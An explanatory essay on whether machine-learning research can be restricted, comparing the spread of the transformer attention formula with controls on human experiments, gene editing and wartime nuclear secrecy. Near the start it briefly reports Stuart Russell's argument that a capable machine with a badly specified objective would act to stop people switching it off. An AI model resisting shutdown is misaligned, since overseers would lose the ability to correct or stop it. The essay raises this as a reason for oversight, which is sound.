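# Can machine-learning research be restricted?

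## What would be restricted, and why might it be impossible?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. A translation program, for instance, processes millions of pairs of English and German sentences and adjusts its internal numbers until its output is close to the human translations. Those numbers are called the model weights, and the trained program is called a model. The method for adjusting the numbers, or for running the model afterwards, is an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that a person can write down as mathematics or code.

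Some people want governments to halt or regulate basic research on such algorithms, as well as the products companies build with them. The demand is fairly new. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, quoted with approval a summary of the debate at the time. It said that worried and unworried researchers agreed that nobody should "start trying to ban AI research". *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of the book, reproduces the passage.

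One motive for restriction is fear of losing control of AI. Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a highly capable machine with a badly specified objective would act to stop people from switching it off. Another motive is fear that people would build or use dangerous systems on purpose. National advantage is a different kind of motive, since a government may want to keep a method from its rivals while still using it at home.

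### Research, development and deployment

Basic research seeks general knowledge or methods. In development, a team produces a particular model by choosing algorithms, collecting data and training the model until it performs well enough. Deployment puts that model to use, for example by opening it to the public or building it into a hospital's software. A rule can restrict one of these activities without restricting the others. The World Economic Forum's *Understanding AI Development* reports that when Russell and more than 1,000 others signed a letter calling for a six-month halt in AI development, he stressed that the letter was not a ban on AI research.

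Deployment is fairly easy to distinguish from research and development, but those two are harder to separate from each other because machine learning is experimental. A researcher can seldom prove on paper that a new algorithm beats the old one. She has to train a model with it and measure the result, so basic research includes a good deal of small-scale model building. It differs from development in its purpose, which is to learn whether a method works rather than to produce a model for a product. Both use the same machines and much the same code, and often the same employer pays for both.

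### An idea that fits on one line

The transformer is a good example of what basic machine-learning research produces. It is a design for neural networks, which are models made of many layers of simple arithmetic. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. The leading translation systems of the time mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. The transformer removes that wait by letting every word draw directly on every other word, through an operation called attention.

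For each word the model computes three lists of numbers. The query encodes what information would help in interpreting this word, the key encodes what information the word has to offer to others, and the value carries that information. Take the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it burst", and suppose that the model is processing "it". The model multiplies the query for "it" with the key of each word, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum (the dot product) is large where query and key match well. The model then divides each sum by the square root of the length of the lists. Next it applies the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Finally it takes the average of all the values, using those weights. In symbols:

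$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of the queries, keys and values for all the words, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of each query and key. Vaswani and colleagues used lists of 64 numbers, so the divisor was 8. Suppose, for simplicity, that "it" attends only to "dog" and "ball", with dot products of 8 and 24. Dividing by 8 gives 1 and 3. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to each of these powers and divides each result by their total, giving weights of about 12 per cent for "dog" and 88 per cent for "ball". The model's new representation of "it" is then mostly information about the ball.

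Most of this formula was already in use before 2017. Vaswani and colleagues described their version as identical to existing dot-product attention except for the divisor, which they added to keep the scores from growing too large. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then a sum of 64 products has variance 64 and a typical size of 8. Scores that large can make softmax put nearly all the weight on one word. In the example above, undivided scores of 8 and 24 would give "ball" more than 99.9999 per cent of the weight. A small change in the scores would then hardly alter the output, so training would make little progress. Dividing by 8 brings the typical score back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was the cause of the problem but did not prove it. The paper's larger novelty was to build a whole translation system on attention, without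 the word-by-word machinery.

The formula doesn't include the numbers a model learns in training. Those are in separate tables that convert each word into its query, key and value. Someone who copies the formula therefore has an algorithm but not a trained model.

The formula is still trivial to copy. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) restated it within a year, in different notation and with an alternative to softmax. *KoSpeech* (2020), which describes an open-source toolkit for Korean speech recognition, applied it to sound. It reproduces the formula correctly, but credits the divisor with a gain in efficiency that Vaswani and colleagues had attributed to fast code for multiplying tables. By 2025 the formula was in a textbook, *Machine Learning*. *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (2026) prints it in an appendix, along with much of the original wording,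 almost nine years after it was first published. A government that wanted to withdraw the formula would have to find all of these documents and every program that implements it, and then deal with the people who know it by heart.

A method that is easy to copy can still be hard to discover. According to a footnote in the 2017 paper, one of its eight authors built and tested "countless model variants", and two others spent "countless long days" on the software. Training the final models took up to three and a half days on a machine with eight specialised processors. Before publication, anyone who wanted to restrict this research had to deal with eight people, nearly all of them at Google, but afterwards they had to deal with every reader of the paper.

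### The case for impossibility

A medical experiment needs a clinic, a licence and a person's body, and an inspector can visit the clinic. Sceptics about restricting machine-learning research argue first that it needs no such place. Its product is text, which crosses borders easily, and an author silenced in one country can publish in another, or anonymously. Suppressing a single author also achieves little, because the ingredients of the next advance are already public and many other people are trying to combine them. The dot product, softmax and attention, for example, were all in the literature before 2017. A ban would have to stop every researcher, every year, because a single publication would end it permanently. The first researchers to obey would be the conscientious ones, so a ban that others evaded would leave the field to people who care less about the danger. Advocates of a ban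 fear that better algorithms would put superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within reach of ordinary computers, but even they concede, in If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?*, that no law can prevent scientists from thinking.

Russell gives some support to the view that restriction is impossible. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell* interview, he considered the option of simply not making machines more intelligent than humans and said "I think that's really hard to do", adding that he was not proposing it as a feasible course. His remark deserves some weight because he takes the danger seriously and would have reason to welcome an easy way out. But he was speaking of permanently giving up a whole class of machine, which is a much larger undertaking than restricting certain lines of research. He also did not mention the free movement of ideas. A few minutes earlier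 he had spoken of a vast research community and of massive investment by governments and corporations, which are obstacles of will and money that would remain even if every algorithm were kept secret.

Under this argument, a restriction also fails unless it is complete and permanent. Whether that standard is right depends on the motive for the restriction. A government seeking national advantage may be content with a two-year lead, and a leak after three years would do it little harm. Someone who fears misuse by small groups benefits from every obstacle that keeps unskilled people from using a method. For someone who expects a single uncontrolled system to be catastrophic, delay helps only if people use the time to make such systems safe, and in that case the sceptic's demand for completeness is close to fair.

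### Where a restraint can act

"Restricting research" covers at least five different interventions.

1. Funding. A government or foundation can refuse to pay for the work. This hurts most where the work is expensive. *Limiting science* (1978), a biologist's essay written when molecular biology faced similar questions, records that the field had met no financial restraint because it was cheap beside "big science".
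2. Experiments. A law can require permission before an experiment begins. Medical researchers, for example, apply to an institutional review board, a committee that must approve research on human subjects in advance.
3. Publication. A government can forbid authors to publish a result, or treat it as secret from the moment somebody writes it down.
4. Transfer to particular people. Export rules can leave a result in circulation at home and forbid anyone to pass it to foreigners, or to certain foreigners.
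5. Application. A regulator can let everybody know a method and still prohibit its use until the user has shown that it is safe.

Text can be copied for free, which weakens restraints on publication and transfer but has much less effect on restraints on experiments and applications. A laboratory that has read every paper still needs money and machines to test a new idea, and a company that uses a known algorithm to serve a billion customers cannot easily hide it. To show that these restraints fail too, a sceptic needs further premises, such as that useful experiments are cheap and easy to conceal, or that a harmful application needs only one determined user.

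In the interview, Russell leaned toward controlling how the technology is applied. He said that a surgeon with a wrong idea about an operation finds out after three or four patients, but a drug company may sell billions of pills before anyone notices the heart attacks, which is why the United States has a Food and Drug Administration to examine medicines before they go on sale. Software spreads harm on the same scale, and he complained that nobody had asked social media companies for evidence of safety before they let their algorithms choose what billions of people read. When Fridman asked whether regulators could oversee algorithms at all, Russell said he thought so but expected it to take time, because nobody had yet worked out what the stages of a drug trial would correspond to for an algorithm.

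### What makes control easier

Four conditions help explain why some restrictions on science have held far better than others. The first three come from a 2025 review of past restrictions on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research, which used them to explain why the United States could keep nuclear weapons research fairly secret in the early Cold War.

A restriction is easier to enforce if officials can recognise what it forbids. A censor who comes across the exact critical mass of uranium-235 (the amount that will sustain a chain reaction) knows what he has found. He would have seen nothing comparable in the transformer, which in June 2017 looked like a faster way to translate English into German and French, tested also on the grammatical analysis of English sentences. Even with hindsight, anyone writing a rule against the attention formula would have to decide whether it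 covers the 2018 version without softmax, or the older version without the divisor. The field itself is also hard to define, and a broad rule would cover a lot of ordinary mathematics. In written testimony to the US Senate, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell said that AI "is not a single technology" and that it draws on well-developed mathematical theories in several areas.

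Control is also easier when the activity needs physical inputs that are scarce or hard to hide. A bomb programme needs uranium mines, reactors and unusual equipment, and a clinical trial needs patients. Meeting this condition can make up for weakness in the previous one. An official who controls the supply of enriched uranium has less need to understand every physics paper, because a reader with the right equations but no uranium cannot build the weapon.

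The third condition is that others cannot easily rediscover the result or find a substitute for it. Keeping a result secret can delay others by years if they would need years of experiments to find it, but only by a few months if several groups are about to reach it. Russell told Fridman that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented a reactor in 1934 and kept the patent secret because he feared what was coming in Europe. But others continued the research in Germany and elsewhere, and by 1939, as Russell recalled, there was a French patent on a nuclear weapon.

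The first three conditions concern the research, while the fourth is whether the people who must enforce the rule want to. They may be governments, universities, journals, employers or the scientists themselves, and any of them can let a workable rule lapse if they expect to gain more from the research than from restricting it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Russell gave this kind of explanation for the lack of early oversight of nuclear weapons, saying that the countries able to impose it were "already in an arms race and a war".

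## How are experiments on people controlled, and how well do the controls hold?

Medicine is the usual example of a science that governments have managed to restrict. Its rules grew out of scandals over several decades, and they apply to journal editors, hospitals and funders as well as scientists.

### From Nuremberg to the Common Rule

In 1947 an American court at Nuremberg convicted sixteen people after a trial over experiments that had killed and maimed concentration-camp prisoners. The judges set out ten conditions for a permissible experiment, which became the Nuremberg Code. The first is the subject's voluntary consent. Others require the scientist to let a subject quit, and to stop if the experiment seems likely to end in injury or death. The Code made individual scientists responsible for meeting these conditions, but it gave nobody the job of reviewing experiments before they began.

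The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. The Declaration isn't law either, and relies on the medical profession to apply it. In 1975 the Association revised it to say that an independent committee should examine the plan of each experiment, and that journals should not accept reports of experiments that broke its principles. Refusing to publish hurts a researcher whose career depends on papers, but the experiment is already over by the time an editor sees the paper.

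The United States tied its rules on human experiments to federal funding. From 1932 to 1972, the Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Congress responded with the National Research Act of July 1974. The act created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which wrote the Belmont Report (*Ethical Principles and Guidelines for the Protection of Human Subjects of Research*, 1979). Federal regulations (45 CFR 46) now put the report's principles into practice. The core of these regulations is the Common Rule, so named because many federal departments adopted the same text.

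### What a review board can do

The Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Privately funded work can fall outside it, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. The procedure below comes from the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

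A university or hospital that wants federal money for research on people first gives the government a written assurance that it will comply with the rules. Studies that pose more than minimal risk then go to a meeting of the institutional review board, which must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has rejected. Federally supported research may not start until the institution has certified the board's approval.

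Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have chosen subjects fairly and minimised the risks to them. It must also find the remaining risks reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge to be gained. In most cases each subject must consent after learning the study's purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, and the alternatives. A consent form may not release the researchers from liability for negligence. The board can send an observer, and it can suspend the study if the researchers break the board's conditions or a subject suffers unexpected serious harm.

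The main federal sanction is the loss of funding. A department head can cut off support for a project when an institution has materially failed to comply, and can hold a researcher's past failures against later applications, even if the government did not regulate the research involved. A state medical board can also take away a doctor's licence, and a prosecutor can bring charges if the experiment involved a crime.

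In 1980, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with genetically altered cells, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his review board's approval. He lost his post as head of department and some of his federal grants. The sanctions applied even though he had done the work abroad, but they came after he had treated the patients.

Researchers may treat approval in advance as paperwork. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) complained that it had become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and proposed that reviewers also look at studies afterwards.

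### The knowledge stays free

The clause of the Common Rule that matters most for a comparison with machine learning is section 46.111(a)(2). Under it, a board weighing the risks of a study should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. If a psychologist wanted to test which messages best persuade people to distrust an election, the board would consider whether the messages might distress the volunteers or whether a leak of their answers could harm them, but not what a propagandist might do with the results.

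The clause is lopsided because the importance of the expected knowledge counts in favour of a study, but later harm from using that knowledge does not count against it. The practical case for this is that a board of five can judge whether a dose is safe but has no special skill in predicting what society will do with a discovery. A board that tried to predict this could block almost any study.

*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the federal Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), recommends that boards also try to reduce risks to living people who are not subjects but whom the research exposes to harm. This would cover, for instance, the family of a volunteer whom researchers had deliberately infected. It would still not cover people harmed later by somebody else's use of the findings.

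The Common Rule therefore restricts what researchers may do to people. It does not restrict what anyone may learn, publish or teach.

### Why most machine-learning research falls outside

The rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with the person or by using identifiable private records or tissue. According to *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), review boards such as Stanford University's do not count a study as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour. They therefore never review most AI research.

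Training data often comes from people, but using it seldom brings a study under full review. The Common Rule exempts research that reuses publicly available identifiable information. It also exempts reuse where the researcher records the data so that nobody can readily be identified, and does not contact or re-identify anyone. Under the rule, researchers can therefore train a model on public web pages written by millions of people without getting consent from any of them. Bernstein and colleagues note that the people who wrote this material may not agree that researchers are free to use it.

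Machine-learning research does come under review when it experiments on volunteers, as in a laboratory test of an assistive robot, but whether review is required depends partly on who employs the researcher. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether the emotional tone of posts affected what the users wrote. After Adam Kramer and two colleagues published the results in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014, the journal added an expression of concern about consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

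### Stanford's review of harm to society

In 2020, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein, the philosopher Debra Satz and several colleagues set up Stanford's Ethics and Society Review to fill part of this gap. In Stanford University's *Q&A*, Bernstein traced the idea to an email from Satz about a rejected grant application, in which she remarked that review boards looked at risks to human subjects rather than to human society. The review has power because Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) agreed to withhold grant money until researchers complete it.

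Applicants describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. After the institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund, at least two members of a panel from several disciplines read each one. The panel may accept the plan or ask for more work, and in rare cases it can advise against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further work on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. One team, for example, was designing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. The researchers promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. Another team planned software to analyse satellite images and acknowledged that authoritarian states might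 use it to watch people. The panel replied that naming the danger had no "teeth", but let the project go ahead without requiring an answer.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants, and 23 replied. Of these, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because the programme included an ethics review. The survey shows that researchers will tolerate such a process, but not whether the process prevented harm.

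The scheme has since grown to over 160 proposals and more than $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Reviewers raised the risk of bias in 80 per cent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. One group had proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised that somebody could use it to find poisons. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the panel for help.

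Other funders have the same kind of power. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme applied an ethics review to every proposal it considered funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council says in its *Framework for research ethics* that it considers ending a grant if an ethics committee requires changes so large that the project no longer qualifies for support. UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) reports that the CHIPS and Science Act in the United States directs the National Science Foundation to consider ethical and social issues when it judges proposals. None of these requirements binds a company that pays for its own research, and a good deal of machine-learning research happens in such companies.

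### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing is a closer test of the sceptic's argument, because the knowledge is public and governments have tried to stop one use of it. CRISPR-Cas9, which biologists described in 2012, uses a short guide molecule to lead a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. Edits to a patient's blood or liver cells normally aren't inherited, but an edit to an early embryo can reach every cell of the future person, including the eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations.

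Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, counts 70 countries whose laws treat creating gene-edited babies as too dangerous. The United States blocks it through the budget. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo requires the FDA's permission for a clinical trial, and since the end of 2015 a budget rider has forbidden the agency to spend money considering such requests. An older rider bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Both riders expire unless Congress renews them, and neither stops a privately funded laboratory from editing embryos that will never become a pregnancy.

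Two American national academies said that editing heritable human genes might one day be permissible, but only after more research and to prevent serious disease (reported in KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK*, 2017).

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable a gene that most strains of the virus rely on to enter cells. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018. On 25 November Antonio Regalado, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review*, revealed the project after finding an entry for it in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui announced the births in online videos and defended his work at a conference in Hong Kong on 28 November.

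The controls that should have prevented He Jiankui's experiment all failed. According to the official Chinese account, he forged the ethics approval, raised the money himself and had other people take blood tests in place of the volunteers, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. The consent form described the project as work on an AIDS vaccine. Several scientists in the United States knew of his plans, but none made them public.

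The punishments were more effective. His university dismissed him and no journal published the experiment. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. The official account of the trial mentioned a third child. He was convicted of practising medicine without a licence, because China's rules against implanting edited embryos carried no criminal penalty. China made implanting them a specific offence in 2021.

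The example may have discouraged others. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, said he wanted to implant edited embryos too. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and he isn't known to have gone ahead.

CRISPR itself stayed public throughout the affair, and governments that ban edited babies have seen no need to keep the method secret. Laboratories all over the world use it. Two of its inventors won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2020. In 2023, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, the FDA approved the first CRISPR-based therapy, a treatment for sickle cell disease.

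### Companies test the ban

The ban has been easy to maintain so far because the method was too crude for most scientists to want to use it on a future child. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this has caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of whole chromosomes. Base editing, a newer technique, changes a single letter instead. Hunt reports two new studies that used it on human embryos. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist not involved in the studies, had considered embryo editing "a non-starter" six years earlier but now thought that therapeutic use might be possible in future. Others were alarmed, according to *Experts call human-embryo-editing study a 'gateway' to ethically questionable uses* (Dattaro, 2026).

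Investors have noticed the same progress. Undark lists Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as startups that were considering edited pregnancies in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. The equipment is also widespread because the work builds on ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which accounted for about 96,000 births in the United States in 2023.

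So far Origin appears to be working within the law. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes its New York laboratory, where scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test which editing tools might correct a mutation safely. Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the restriction on the FDA. The ban has therefore not stopped the research that would make edited babies practical, but it has given at least one company a reason to argue for changing the law instead of breaking it.

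A company could also move. R. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the committee behind the American academies' 2017 report, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism", with clinics opening wherever the rules are looser. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, worried that a company in a hurry would make a mistake and set the field back.

Some scientists want stricter and more international limits on heritable editing. In March 2019 Eric Lander and seventeen others, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called for a global moratorium. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and other professional and industry bodies called for one lasting ten years. But the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that emerging ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional case for prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework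 Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). If an edit could be undone, that would weaken one of the strongest reasons for the ban, which is that a mistake would pass down the generations.

Human cloning has a similar history, though with less commercial pressure. Ian Wilmut's team published its method for cloning Dolly the sheep in 1997. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty against human cloning the following year and Britain made it a crime in 2001, while the US Congress never passed a general ban. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. The law is probably not the only reason, because cloning is inefficient (Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs) and few people want to clone anyone.

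### The pause of 1974

Scientists have also restricted themselves. By 1973 biologists could join DNA from two organisms and multiply the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria, which might escape and infect people. The committee did not ask anyone to stop using the technique for other purposes, or to keep it secret.

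In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while more dangerous ones required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They advised against a few experiments altogether, including some with highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the field, turned these ideas into conditions for its grants. It relaxed them from the late 1970s as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

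Compliance in the West was good but not perfect. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved one. Soviet scientists continued recombinant DNA experiments during the pause itself, while their government was building a large secret biological weapons programme.

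Conditions were unusually favourable for Berg's committee. It asked a small community, much of it dependent on the same funder, to give up a few experiments for a few months. The scientists and their own staff would also have been the first to catch an escaped microbe. Influenza researchers similarly paused certain experiments on H5N1 bird flu in 2012, but we can learn little from either case about a long halt to work that is expected to bring large profits.

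### How far the controls work

The ban on edited babies appears to have held well, since the only known violations since 2018 involve one team and three children. The true number could be higher. Regalado found the Shenzhen project through a register entry that He Jiankui's own team had filed, and a clinic that wanted to stay hidden would not file one. There has also been little temptation to break the ban, because many couples who carry a genetic disease can use IVF and select an embryo without the mutation. A safe and cheap method of editing would make the temptation much stronger.

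Controls on medical experiments work as well as they do mainly because the experimenter needs other people, who can report him. Volunteers may complain, and clinic staff could lose their licences for taking part. A child whose genes were edited is also lasting evidence of the experiment. A researcher testing a new training algorithm needs no volunteers or clinic staff and leaves no such evidence, so an inspector would have to check something else, such as the computers.

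Easy copying does not explain this difference, because the CRISPR papers are as public as the attention formula. The restriction on gene-edited babies has never depended on keeping those papers secret. Medicine offers a precedent for restricting what people do with an idea, but not for suppressing the idea itself.

That precedent is less reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic. He Jiankui put three children at risk, but the authorities could still punish him and tighten the law afterwards.

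## Have governments kept scientific ideas secret before?

Governments have tried to suppress ideas as well as experiments, but in nuclear physics the first attempt at secrecy came from a refugee scientist with no official backing.

### Szilard's pact

Leo Szilard had kept his 1934 reactor patent secret, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists working on chain reactions share their results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists disliked secrecy on principle. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart reconstructed what happened next from letters, telegrams and interviews.

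In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, these could split further nuclei, and the reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, but Fermi answered "Nuts!"

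By mid-March both men had evidence that fission releases about two neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard then persuaded Fermi to have the journal hold them. But a Paris group under Frédéric Joliot had just published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Nobody had yet published the number per fission, so on 31 March Szilard and his friends cabled Paris a detailed plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

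Leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and Niels Bohr agreed to the pact, although Bohr doubted that anyone could keep an important result from military experts. Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he didn't expect everybody to honour a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If someone else published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. A garbled news report had also led him to think the Americans had already published.

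On 22 April 1939, *Nature* printed an estimate by Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official uranium research. The pact to withhold such results had needed every group able to make the measurement to agree, and any group that kept quiet alone would only have lost the credit.

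### The graphite measurement

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American scientists kept publishing, so Szilard asked authors one by one to withhold their papers. His most famous success concerned carbon. Slow neutrons split uranium much more readily than fast ones, so a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce.

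In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured the chance that a carbon atom absorbs a neutron, which physicists express as an area. Their figure was 3.0 millibarns, low enough for a graphite reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but their senior colleague George Pegram sided with Szilard and the number stayed secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg arrived at 7.5 millibarns, and Bothe concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor. Germany relied on heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that if Fermi had published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

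Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account after going back to the German reports. Both sides used the same method. They put a neutron source in a large block of graphite, measured how far the neutrons spread, and calculated the absorption from

$$\sigma_a=\frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

Here *L* is the typical distance a neutron spreads before an atom absorbs it, *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, and *σ<sub>s</sub>* is the chance that an atom deflects the neutron instead. Both sides took *σ<sub>s</sub>* to be about 4 barns when it is nearly 5. Because *σ<sub>s</sub>* is in the denominator, this error made absorption look too high. Bothe's absorption figure for his graphite, including its impurities, was 9.2 millibarns, but it should have been about 7.7.

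Most of the remaining excess in neutron absorption over pure carbon came from boron. Boron absorbs neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as carbon, so a few parts per million can ruin a reactor. Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning some graphite and measuring the ash, but much of the boron escaped as vapour. Fermi had encountered the same problem of missing boron two weeks earlier.

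The Americans solved their problem with purer graphite. In the winter of 1941–42 they found an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and the manufacturer then ran its furnaces hotter. The graphite in Fermi's first reactor had impurities equivalent to 1.4 parts per million of boron, compared with 6.6 for the German material. German scientists knew about the boron too. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen reported it in April 1941, and an army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but called purer carbon practically impossible to make. Coke was also very scarce because the steel industry needed it.

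The Germans would therefore have learned from Fermi's number that carbon itself was suitable, but they would still have lacked a clean supply. This seems a better explanation than Weart's because it accounts for what the German army knew when it gave up on graphite. It doesn't settle what Germany might have done with the number in the spring of 1940, a year before Hanle's report, when the army was more hopeful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

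### Censorship by committee

In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. But on 15 June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the process. In July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could produce a new explosive element, so withholding Turner's paper had kept the idea secret for about two months.

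The Berkeley paper provoked protests from as far away as Britain, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin to organise proper censorship. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about, and his committee decided which ones to hold back. Authors could expect their papers to be published later with the original date, so they would not lose credit. The arrangement was entirely voluntary, and it came as France was falling to the German army, which had changed many minds. The US government's history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), calls it "very successful in preventing publication".

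In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission. He concluded from their absence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a programme.

### Born secret

After the war, Congress made secrecy compulsory through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of material for them and the use of that material to generate power. Information in this category is secret until the government releases it, even if no official has classified it. People call such information "born secret" because even a physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home has produced a secret. A second Act in 1954 kept the rule but let licensed companies see enough to build power stations.

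Basic physics was harder to keep secret. The Smyth Report, which the government released days after the bombing of Hiroshima, described the atomic bomb project in general terms. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that a high-school physics teacher in the Midwest reportedly used it in 1946 to calculate the size of a bomb. In 1979 the government failed to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed report on weapons development, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first bomb.

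The US government also tested whether others could rediscover its secrets. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes a secret 1964 project at Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, which asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design, but not build, a bomb from unclassified sources. One soon left, and the others took less than three years to produce a design that experts thought would work.

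### Why the bomb spread slowly

If the design was so easy to find, something else must have kept most countries from having a bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) point to skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. They argue that if every designer retired without training a successor, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to repeat much of the original work.

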